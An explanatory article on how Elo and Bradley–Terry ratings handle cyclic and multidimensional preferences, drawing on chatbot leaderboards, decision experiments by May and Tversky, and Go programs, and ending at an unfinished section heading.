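# Can one rating number summarize preferences that cycle or have several dimensions?

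## How pairwise votes become one rating, and what the rating assumes

A rating system takes the results of many two-way contests and gives each competitor one number. The best-known case is chess, for which the physicist Arpad Elo designed the Elo system. A higher Elo rating means better odds of winning the next game. Programmers later used Elo ratings for programs that play chess and Go. Since 2023, a public website called Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) has used nearly the same arithmetic to rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It calculates the ratings from the votes of visitors, who read two anonymous answers and pick the better one.

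Each such match or vote is a pairwise comparison, a contest or judgment that settles which of two options wins. Ratings are convenient because they summarize many comparisons with few numbers. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026 lists 427 language models, which make 90,951 possible pairs, and a reader can use the 427 ratings to calculate a predicted chance of winning for every pair. This summary loses nothing if the results fit together in one particular way, but results can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. People can also weigh helpfulness, honesty and style differently, or want different things altogether. How much a single rating loses in such cases depends on what it assumes.

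### From a rating gap to a winning chance

Most of these systems share a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every option a score s and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A's odds are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, and the natural logarithm of those odds, called the log-odds, is s(A) − s(B). Adding the same constant to every score therefore doesn't change any predicted chance of winning.

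Elo ratings follow the same curve in a different unit, with 10 in place of e and a divisor of 400:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(B) − r(A)) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. On Arena's November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1,507. With that 20-point lead, Gemini's expected share of the decisive votes between the two is 52.9%. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1,305, its expected share is 78%.

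In its original form the Elo system adjusts two ratings after every match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance)

After each game, Elo changes a player's rating by K × (result − predicted chance of winning), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes this as gradient descent, a standard method for reducing a prediction error in small steps, and gives 16 and 32 as the step sizes in Elo's own rule. If K is 32 and a player is rated 100 points below the opponent, the predicted chance of winning is 36%, so a win raises the player's rating by 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and a loss lowers it by about 12. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If the weaker player wins 36% of the time, the gains and losses cancel on average and the gap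 stays near 100.

When ratings are updated match by match, every new result moves them again, so they only stay near the true scores. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that such ratings do not converge to the true scores, while a single fit to all the results does, provided that true scores exist. The constant movement is useful for rating a chess player who improves with practice, but it is mostly noise for a fixed version of a language model. Arena, which began with Elo updates, now fits all its votes at once.

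### How Arena gathers and fits its votes

A visitor to Arena types any prompt and receives two answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, calling a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and LMArena told its users that only votes cast before the reveal count. The platform picks the two models, and it changes its sampling weights as models come and go, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Since 12 May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rankings have also included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into battles partway through. Visitors in those battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had produced the earlier turns, so Arena added a term to its fit for each bias. By 22 November 2026,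 the text leaderboard used 9,241,799 votes.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fits the Bradley–Terry scores that make the recorded votes, taken together, as probable as possible. In 2024 the platform favoured pairs for which another vote would reduce uncertainty most, so some pairs met far more often than others. To correct for this, the fit weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing its pair, and so estimates the scores that would result if every pair met equally often. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes sampling as typically uniform across public models and requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the list. It also states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site sets the sampling probabilities, which is true only if the scores being estimated are those an even schedule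 would produce.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticizes the Elo formula for not accounting for ties, which make up a notable portion of human votes. Chiang and colleagues let a vote take any value between 0 and 1, so a tie can count as half a win for each side. The examples below leave out ties.

### Three groups of users and a cycle

Suppose three equally large groups of users judge models A, B and C.

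| Share of users | Quality they put first | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Helpfulness | A, B, C |
| 1/3 | Honesty | B, C, A |
| 1/3 | Style | C, A, B |

Every user has a clear ranking and always votes by it. The two thirds of users who put helpfulness or style first prefer A to B, the two thirds who put helpfulness or honesty first prefer B to C, and the two thirds who put honesty or style first prefer C to A.

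So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Preferences are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Each user's preferences are transitive, but the majority's are not. The majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied the problem in elections.

In this case, each model wins two thirds of its votes against one rival and one third against the other, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. The fit therefore predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%. Another million votes would not change either figure. A leaderboard would show a three-way tie with narrow error bars, and a reader could easily conclude that users hardly care whether they get A or B, when they actually prefer one of them two to one.

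The tie seems quite reasonable as an answer to "which of the three is best?", since a company that replaced B with A, then A with C, then C with B would please two thirds of its users at each step and end where it began. But the tie is wrong as a forecast of A against B, because it predicts an even split when two thirds of users prefer A.

The scores also depend on who else takes part. Withdraw C, and the remaining votes between A and B fit perfectly with a gap of ln 2, which is 120 Elo points in A's favour. No user has changed their mind about A or B. (By Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, every rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective one must sometimes show this dependence on third options, unless it overrides unanimous preferences or follows one person alone.)

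### The triangle test

A single set of scores can reproduce a table of winning chances if and only if the log-odds around every triangle of options sum to zero. If such scores exist, the log-odds of A against B are s(A) − s(B), those of B against C are s(B) − s(C), and those of C against A are s(C) − s(A), so every score cancels when the three are added.

Balduzzi and colleagues also prove the converse: if every triangle sums to zero, some set of ratings reproduces all the probabilities exactly. To construct the ratings, we can give any one option, say C, a score of zero and give every other option a score equal to its log-odds of beating C. Because the triangle A, B, C sums to zero, the log-odds of A beating B must equal A's score minus B's. The proof assumes that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, because an option that always wins has infinite log-odds, which finite scores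 cannot produce.

In the example with three groups, each step around the triangle has odds of 2 to 1, or log-odds of ln 2. These log-odds sum to 3 ln 2, about 2.08, but a rating can match them exactly only if they sum to zero.

Results are additive when their log-odds are exact differences between scores. This is a strict requirement, because 427 models form 90,951 pairs but have only 426 free score differences. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense [sic] of Intransitivity*, give a general count of the independent ways in which log-odds can depart from any set of scores. For 427 models, there are 90,525. They split every table of log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic component that scores cannot. The count alone doesn't show that real results depart far from additivity. Real results may be close to additive, and probably are on a leaderboard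 whose models differ mainly in general quality.

Checking this is harder in practice because we can only estimate the true chances from votes. If Arena's nine million votes were spread evenly, each possible pair would have about 100. With 100 votes on each of three closely matched pairs, luck alone typically moves the triangle sum by about 0.35 in either direction. A sum of 2.08 would clearly stand out from that noise, but detecting a real departure as small as 0.3 would take many triangles or many more votes.

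### Transitive results that are still not additive

Large political elections rarely produce Condorcet cycles. But even if the majority preferences among language models contain no cycle, the ratings may not match the order those majorities imply. For example, if 55% of users rank a polarizing model A first and 45% rank it last, a majority prefers A to both B and C. If 95% of users also prefer B to C, B can still get a higher rating than A because it beats C so often.

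| Pair | Share won by the first | Log-odds | Share that the Bradley–Terry fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 0.20 | 39% |
| B against C | 95% | 2.94 | 79% |
| A against C | 55% | 0.20 | 71% |

A beats both rivals and B beats C, so the results are transitive, but they are far from additive. Going round the triangle from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.20 + 2.94 − 0.20 = 2.94, which is further from zero than the sum in the Condorcet cycle. Given the other two figures, A would have to beat C 96% of the time for the results to be additive.

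The fit rates B highest, about 77 Elo points above A. That gap implies that A would lose to B by 39% to 61%, but A actually wins a majority against each of B and C. These preferences contain no cycle, so checking only for cycles would miss the failure.

### What the fit returns when the test fails

The last column of the table follows a pattern in which the fitted win rates for A and B have the same averages as their true win rates. A truly wins 55% against each rival, and its fitted rates of 39% and 71% also average 55%. B's true rates are 45% and 95%, its fitted rates are 61% and 79%, and both pairs average 70%.

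At the best fit, each option's predicted wins over all its opponents add up to its observed wins. Otherwise, changing a score would improve the fit. If A had won more often than its score predicts, raising the score would make the recorded votes more probable, and if A had won less often, lowering it would. In a grid of winning chances with one row per option, the fitted and observed rows therefore have the same sums. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that this equality holds exactly at the point where Elo ratings stop moving under batch updates.

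The order of the options follows from the same fact. If A has a higher fitted score than B, then A has a higher predicted chance than B against every third option, and a better-than-even chance against B itself. A's predicted row sum is therefore larger, and so is its observed sum, because the observed sums equal the predicted ones. So when all pairs meet equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit orders options by average win rate, the mean chance of beating the others. This is the order given by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it.

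B comes first because it is almost everyone's first or second choice, and the Borda count rewards that. Many people would defend this outcome, but the users who rank A first could change it. If they all voted for C whenever they saw B against C, B's average would drop from 70% to at most 45%, and A would take the lead.

The condition about equal meetings matters because the schedule of matches can change the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues prove that Elo ratings have a unique equilibrium even when the results contain cycles, as long as the schedule connects all the players. They also prove that whenever results are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. In the example with three groups of users, if the site shows only the pairs A–B and B–C, the fit reproduces both results perfectly. It places A about 120 points above B and B about 120 points above C, which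 puts A about 241 points above C, even though C beats A two to one. If the site shows only B–C and C–A, B comes first and A comes last. Any of the three models can come first with the same users and opinions, whereas additive results would give the same ratings under all of these schedules.

This is why Arena's inverse weighting is useful. It ties the scores to the even schedule, whatever pairs the site happened to draw, but it does not make the results additive. The error bars don't show whether the results are additive, either. Chiang and colleagues chose a method whose intervals remain valid for large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula is false. In that case, the intervals surround the best-fitting scores, which may predict individual pairs badly. Arena also prints a rank spread beside each rank, giving the best and worst places that the intervals allow. This spread also covers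 only the uncertainty from a limited number of votes.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) extend the average-win-rate result to chatbot training. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a scoring model to them with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The scoring model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer. Anything else that affected the choice, such as who the person was or which quality they had in mind, is called hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited choices between evenly drawn pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, averaged over all the hidden context.

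Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for students applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the scores push the grant out of the answers. The majority gains slightly, while the loss may decide whether poorer students can afford college. The problem is in the votes as much as in the fit, because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed procedure can always recover the order by average benefit from such votes, however many it receives. They also show that the fit does recover this order if the hidden differences act on every option like the same independent random noise, under a mild condition on the noise's shape. Something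 like this is fair to assume when the differences come from lapses of attention, but hard to assume when a grant matters enormously to some people and hardly at all to others.

### One table, three possible causes

The cycle of two-to-one results among A, B and C came from users who disagreed, but a single person could produce the same percentages. Suppose she ranks the answers A, B, C on helpfulness, B, C, A on honesty, and C, A, B on style. If she judges each pair on one of these qualities, picked at random, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. If she instead always chooses the answer that wins on more of the qualities, her votes form the same cycle without any randomness.

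Cycles can also arise without a judge. Three game-playing programs can beat each other in a circle because each has a style that works well against one opponent and badly against the other. Rock, paper, scissors is the extreme case. Balduzzi and colleagues note that Elo rates all three the same, so it predicts an even match between paper and rock even though paper always wins.

The triangle sum is 2.08 both for the disagreeing users and for the person who attends to one quality at a time, and a Bradley–Terry fit returns the same three equal scores in both cases, but the remedies differ. When users disagree, rating each group separately removes the cycle because each group has a consistent ranking. Dividing up the users doesn't help if one person is weighing several qualities; one would have to ask her about each quality separately. In a contest whose result depends on the matchup, a forecast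 has to account for the specific opponent as well as both competitors' general strength.

A cycle can come from disagreement between people or from one person's conflicting preferences. To tell which, one can ask the same person to judge all three pairs several times and check whether the answers are consistent. Arena has little data suited to this test. In January 2024 it had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each, and users wrote their own prompts, so two people had rarely judged answers to the same prompt.

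## People choosing between options with several qualities: May's and Tversky's experiments

The mathematician Kenneth May asked individuals to judge all three pairs among three options to challenge utility theory, which represents a person's preferences by giving each option a number. He argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that in many economic situations such numbers cannot reflect people's preferences even approximately, because people who judge by many criteria will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

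May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, whom Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe as follows:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

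In May's experiment, 62 students chose between pairs of potential partners. A was more intelligent and richer than B, B was more intelligent and better-looking than C, and C was better-looking and richer than A. Seventeen students (27%) chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The other 45 gave a consistent ranking, and 21 of them ranked the partners from most to least intelligent. May proposed that the 17 chose whichever partner was better on more of the three qualities.

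The 27% is weak evidence by itself. Someone who flips a fair coin for each of three pairs has eight equally likely sets of answers, and two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction. Coin flipping would therefore produce cycles 25% of the time, or for 15 to 16 students out of 62.

The direction of the cycles is much better evidence. Students who chose by flipping coins would be equally likely to cycle in either direction, but no student chose A over C, C over B, and B over A. If both directions were equally likely, the chance that all 17 cycles would go the way May's explanation predicts is 1 in 131,072. That rules out coin flips, but other kinds of randomness are harder to exclude because each student judged each pair only once.

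### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked the same people to choose between the same pairs of gambles many times. He used five gambles, each paying a fixed sum with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Payoff | Probability of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
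| $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, on which 7/24 is hard to tell from 8/24. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and choose the gamble with the higher payoff, but to choose the one with the higher probability when the difference was large. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

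A person who ignores probability differences of up to 2/24 prefers $5.00 to $4.75, $4.75 to $4.50, $4.50 to $4.25, and $4.25 to $4.00, because the probabilities in each pair differ by only 1/24. But the $5.00 and $4.00 gambles differ by 4/24, so she prefers the $4.00 gamble, which completes a cycle. Three gambles are enough for a cycle, since she prefers $5.00 to $4.50 and $4.50 to $4.00, but $4.00 to $5.00. With a different threshold, her preferences would still cycle as long as she ignored a difference of 1/24 and noticed one of 4/24.

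Tversky first looked for people who might behave this way. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates judged the four neighbouring pairs and the most distant pair three times each. He kept the eight who usually took the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually took the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one. A coin flipper would meet both conditions with probability 5/32, so about three of the 18 would be expected to pass by luck alone. The eight then came back once a week for five weeks and judged every pair 20 times in all, mixed with other gambles that made earlier answers hard to remember. They knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money.

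The first participant's choices follow the predicted pattern closely:

| Difference in probability | How often he took the higher payoff |
|---|---|
| 1/24 (four pairs) | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| 2/24 (three pairs) | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 3/24 (two pairs) | 45%, 40% |
| 4/24 (one pair) | 15% |

Tversky defined a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this definition, six of the eight participants had intransitive preferences, and all the violations went in the predicted direction. His significance test rejected transitivity for five participants.

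The effect depended on the spacing of the gambles. When Tversky gave 36 other students the five pairs from his preliminary session, 13 met the selection criterion. Only six met it when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he cut the steps in payoff from 25 cents to 10. Five or six of 36 would meet it by flipping coins, so the altered sets showed little effect. Tversky was asking whether anyone could produce reliable cycles and under what conditions, and his results provide little evidence of how common cycles are.

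### What a cycle rate can show

In a second experiment, Tversky had students choose between college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He selected 15 of 36 students in a similar way, then adjusted the score gaps between five new applicants to the threshold each student seemed to use. Cycles made up 30.7% of all triples of applicants. The best-fitting transitive choice probabilities would have produced 19.9%, and Tversky's rule 30.2%.

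Those comparisons are more useful than a comparison with the 25% that coin flips would give. A person with a clear ranking who slips on a random 10% of answers produces a cycle in only 9% of triples, so a rate well below 25% can still be far higher than her slips would explain. The cycle rate is even less informative when there are many options. With five options, at most half of the triples can be cycles, and Tversky noted that this maximum falls towards 25% as options are added. With a very long list, even someone with the most cyclic preferences possible would have nearly the same cycle rate as a coin flipper. Tversky instead recommended using a few well-chosen options and repeating the choices many times.

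None of the students in the second experiment noticed that their choices were intransitive. Most participants said afterwards that people's choices are and should be transitive. One participant, shown his own cycles, supposed that he had made a mistake, but after Tversky explained the rule to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a trader can charge her a little for each swap until she is back with her original option and has less money. Tversky accepted that transitivity is a compelling principle but doubted that breaking it is always irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually gives a good answer, and he had designed his gambles to exploit the cases where it doesn't. He gave the example of a man who sets out to buy a $2,089 car and accepts one accessory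 after another because each adds little to the price. The man ends up with a $2,593 car and may then prefer the basic model.

### Adding up differences

May's students and Tversky's gamblers could both have been comparing options one quality at a time. Tversky described this with a general model, in which a person takes the difference between A and B on each quality, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage with some function f, and adds up the results:

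A is preferred to B if f₁(difference on quality 1) + f₂(difference on quality 2) + … > 0

If every f multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the sum is A's weighted total minus B's. Each option then has its own score, so preferences are transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more qualities, no other continuous, increasing functions guarantee transitivity. With two qualities, the two functions must be the same apart from a change of units. If they aren't, some possible options form a cycle, though the ones on offer may not.

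In May's explanation, f gives one point per quality to the better option, however small the difference. In Tversky's rule, f is zero for small differences in probability, and for large ones it is big enough to outweigh the other qualities. The theorem also covers a person who uses all the information but counts a doubled difference as more than double.

Preferences can form a cycle even when a person prefers one option to another only if it is better on nearly every quality. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that preferring whichever option wins on at least 11 of 12 qualities seems hard to fault, but can produce a cycle among 12 options. This happens if the options are ranked from 1 to 12 on the first quality, and the ranking on each further quality is the previous one with the top option moved to the bottom. Option 1 then beats option 2 on 11 qualities, option 2 beats option 3 on 11, and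 so on until option 12 beats option 1 on 11. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, compares universities on research, teaching and outside impact, and similarly concludes that cyclic preferences can be quite reasonable when several criteria matter.

### Cycles from a changing ranking

Tversky assumed that a person prefers whichever of two options she chooses more often. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that the majorities of one person's choices over time can form a cycle for the same reason that majorities of voters can. They imagine an adviser who always meets her student at the closer of two places on offer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places by distance changes with the day. Her preferences are transitive at every moment, but over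 many weeks she picks, two thirds of the time in each case, the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre.

May's result could have arisen in a similar way. If each student had ranked the partners by intelligence, looks or wealth, choosing one of the three at random for every pair, 8/27 of the students would have cycled in the direction May found and 1/27 in the other, or about 18 and 2 of the 62. May found 17 and 0. The one-sided cycles therefore rule out students choosing by coin flip, but the students may still have been switching between rankings. Random switching alone can't fully explain the results, since it predicts that about nine students would rank the partners from most to least intelligent, and 21 did.

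Regenwetter and colleagues call this a mixture model and test it with the triangle inequality, which one can write as:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of these three choices, so the average number of agreements across a mixture of transitive rankings cannot exceed 2. The same limit applies to the cycle in the opposite direction. If every triple of options satisfies both limits and there are no more than five options, some mixture of transitive rankings reproduces all the percentages.

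This requirement differs from Tversky's. The adviser's choices form a majority cycle but pass, because they add up to exactly 2. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time, has no majority cycle. But her choices fail, because she chooses C over A 30% of the time, and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 is 2.1, which is more than 2.

Tversky's first participant chose $5.00 over $4.50 in 70% of cases, $4.50 over $4.00 in 60%, and $4.00 over $5.00 in 85%, for a sum of 2.15. He exceeded the limit by only three choices out of 60, which could easily be luck, and the full test on all his choices gives a p-value of 0.34. The third participant's choices are harder to attribute to luck. He chose $5.00 over $4.25 in 60% of cases, $4.25 over $4.00 every time, and $4.00 over $5.00 in 75%, for a sum of 2.35 and a p-value of 0.01. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the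 eight participants exceeded a limit, but only this one did so significantly. Another was borderline, at 0.05. They add that one significant result among eight people selected from 18 for their tendency to cycle may be due to chance.

Tversky also used the wrong reference distribution for his statistical test, as Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985. Regenwetter and colleagues report that with the right one, only one of his violations of majority transitivity remained significant. Twenty years later, Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models by Bayesian methods and supported Tversky's conclusions, but they did not include mixtures of rankings among the models. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) say the controversy continues because Tversky's analysis did not let each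 participant have a different true order. *Risky decision making*, a later study of the same question, adds that people whose rankings change may also make response errors.

### Later experiments

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students not selected for a tendency to cycle. They raised the payoffs to 2007 prices and again collected 20 choices per pair. They also added a set of cash gambles with equal expected values and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Only two of the 54 sets of choices violated the triangle inequalities significantly, and a 5% error rate would produce two or three by chance.

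Both violations came from the same person, though, one in each cash set, and both had p-values below 0.01. If the two sets are independent, chance would produce this in fewer than one study in a hundred. This person's choices probably don't fit a mixture of strict rankings. The person may not have cyclic preferences, however, because the experiment did not let people say they were indifferent between two gambles.

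The 52 sets that passed don't prove transitivity either. Someone who follows Tversky's rule half the time and otherwise takes the higher probability has cyclic preferences half the time. But her sums never exceed 2, because they average at most 3 from the rule and 1 from the other habit. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might account for the same data, but prefer the simpler explanation. Using 1,000 alternatives drawn at random, they also estimated that their test would detect 77% of violations. The share could be quite different for the mild violations that occur when someone follows Tversky's rule only some of the time.

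They reanalyzed two other studies with many choices per participant and found no significant violations among five people, but four among 12 birds.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for cycles with another kind of lottery. For example, one lottery pays $2, $4 or $9, a second pays $1, $6 or $8, and a third pays $3, $5 or $7, with each payoff equally likely. All three pay $5 on average. The first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has the same chance of paying more than the third, and so does the third of paying more than the first. A person who picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore cycle without misjudging anything. Butler and Pogrebna designed their lotteries around this paradox and argue that preferences are predictably intransitive, even after considering transitive explanations that allow for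 random variation.

In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He studied repeated choices between potential romantic partners, the same subject as May's. They compared four transitive models with four that allow intransitive preferences, and all the transitive models explained the choices better. Together, these experiments suggest that stable cycles in one person's preferences are rare, except perhaps with options designed to produce them.

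The adviser's choices form the same two-to-one cycle as the votes of the three groups of users, so a Bradley–Terry fit would fail for her too, even though her preferences never cycle. Ranking the places separately for each building would remove her cycle, but it would not remove the cycle of a person who always chooses the option that wins on more qualities, as May supposed.

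## Three Go programs that beat each other in a circle

Game-playing programs can form a cycle too. Balduzzi and colleagues examine three programs that play the board game Go. Two are versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. One version relied on AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on its policy network, which suggests moves. The third program is Zen, an older commercial product.

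| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings give the right favourite only when the policy version plays Zen. They wrongly favour the policy version over the value version, and the value version over Zen. Any ranking gets at least one favourite wrong in a cycle, but putting the value version first, the policy version second and Zen third would have got two right.

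These predictions use ratings fitted to eight programs, but ratings fitted to these three alone would pick the wrong favourite in the same two pairings. A Bradley–Terry fit orders programs by average win rate, which is 65% for the policy version, 55% for the value version and 30% for Zen. The policy version comes first because it beats Zen heavily.

Balduzzi and colleagues print the win rates to one decimal place, so the 100% could stand for anything from 95% up, and they do not give the number of games. Ruling out an even match between Zen and the value version would take about 100 games at a 60% win rate, so the cycle itself could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the failure of the Elo formula. If the value version beats the policy version 70% of the time, and the policy version beats Zen at least 95% of the time, the value version would have to beat Zen at least about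 98% of the time to fit the formula, but it lost most of those games.

### Splitting a table of log-odds in two

The Hodge decomposition separates the part of a table that ratings can explain from the part that they can't. Balduzzi and colleagues take it from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, which Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye published in 2011. It needs finite log-odds, so a win rate of 100% won't do. Suppose instead that A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 73% of the time. The log-odds are then 2, 2 and 1:

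| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Averaging each row, counting the zero for an option against itself, gives ratings of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The differences between these ratings are the predicted log-odds, which are 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C, and 2 for A against C. These predictions are the transitive part of the table. Subtracting them from the original log-odds leaves 1, 1 and −1. This remainder is the cyclic component, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all with log-odds of 1.

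With three options, a shortcut for finding the cyclic component is to add the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A, which gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and divide the sum equally among the three sides, giving 1 per side. In larger tables, the cyclic component can be calculated for all the triangles at once using the row averages.

If we multiply the transitive and cyclic parts entry by entry and add up the products, the total is zero, so the sums of squares of the two parts add up to that of the original log-odds. The three log-odds have squares of 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 9. The transitive part accounts for 6 of this and the cyclic part for 3, or a third. In the example with three equal groups of users, every row averages zero, so the whole table is cyclic.

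The row averages equal the Bradley–Terry scores when the results are additive. Otherwise they can differ, because a Bradley–Terry fit matches average win rates and the decomposition averages log-odds.

### A cyclic component without a cycle

A beats both rivals in this table and B beats C, so the results contain no cycle even though a third of the squared log-odds is cyclic. Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* uses the same two parts, transitive and cyclic, to show when a cyclic component produces an actual cycle. The transitive part is fixed at 1, 1 and 2, and the size of the cyclic component varies. A still beats C when that size is below 2, the two are even at 2, and the three options form a cycle only above 2. The paper deals mainly with numerical outcomes such as winning margins, but the arithmetic is the same for log-odds.

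Hamilton and colleagues propose a single number for how far results depart from what ratings can explain:

intransitivity = (1 + size of the cyclic component) / (1 + size of the transitive part)

The size is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They call a game predominantly transitive if the score is below 1 and effectively intransitive if it is above 1. The table above scores 0.77. If the cyclic component were one and a half times as large, the score would be 1.05, but A would still beat C 62% of the time and there would still be no cycle. A score above 1 therefore indicates that ratings explain less than half of the pattern, which can happen without a cycle. In simulated games of rock, paper, scissors, Hamilton and colleagues needed more than 1,000 games per pair for the score to settle firmly, although a rough value appeared much sooner.

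It is also hard to tell which options cause a cyclic component. If only A, B and C form a cycle and everything else is additive, the triangle A, B, D also fails the triangle test, because it shares the side from A to B. In a table of eight programs, one three-way cycle makes 15 other triangles fail. With four or more options, different combinations of triangles can also add up to the same cyclic component. For example, the cycle B, C, D equals a combination of three cycles that all include A.

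Singh and Davidov therefore look for the smallest set of three-way cycles, or triangles, that explains the data. Their method first tests each pair for a cyclic component and marks the pairs where it is clearly not zero. It then adds triangles to the model, starting with those whose three sides are all marked pairs, until a statistical test no longer finds a misfit. They prove that with enough comparisons of every pair, the chosen triangles can almost certainly reproduce the true cyclic component. They also prove that the method finds exactly the right triangles if no two of the right triangles share a side and the tests become strict enough as data accumulate. The method assumes that a few cycles produced the data, and they acknowledge that one generally cannot test this directly.

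### Why adding up several skills gives one number

Giving each program several ratings does not improve on Elo if the weights are the same in every match, because a single total can replace them. Suppose program A has an attack rating of 3 and a defence rating of 1, program B has 1 and 4, and attack counts double. A's total is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and B's is 2 × 1 + 4 = 6, and the prediction depends only on the difference between these totals. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this holds for any number of skills.

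To represent a cycle, the value of a skill has to depend on the opponent. Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, does this by giving each player a rating r and two further coordinates, x and y:

log-odds of A beating B = r(A) − r(B) + x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

The extra term multiplies A's two coordinates by weights from B. Swapping the players reverses its sign, so the two predicted chances of winning still add up to 100%. If every x and y is zero, the formula is ordinary Elo.

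The two coordinates place each player at a point on a plane. The extra term is the product of A's distance from the centre, B's distance from the centre, and the sine of the angle from A to B. The sine is positive if B is less than half a turn anticlockwise from A, so the term gives A an advantage over players on that side and a disadvantage against players on the other. If three players are evenly spaced on a circle around the centre, each has an advantage over the next one anticlockwise, including the third over the first.

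For example, ratings of 1, 0 and −1 and a circle with a radius of 1.07 reproduce the table of log-odds above. Neighbouring points are a third of a turn apart, and the sine of that angle is 0.87, so the size of the cyclic component is 1.07 × 1.07 × 0.87, or about 1. This is added to A's rating difference with B, giving log-odds of 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, and subtracted from its rating difference with C, giving 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1.

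Four players at the corners of a square form a cycle in which opposite corners are evenly matched. More complicated tables may not fit on a circle, or even on one plane. For these, mElo can give each player more pairs of coordinates, and each extra pair adds one term to the formula.

### How well mElo fits eight Go programs

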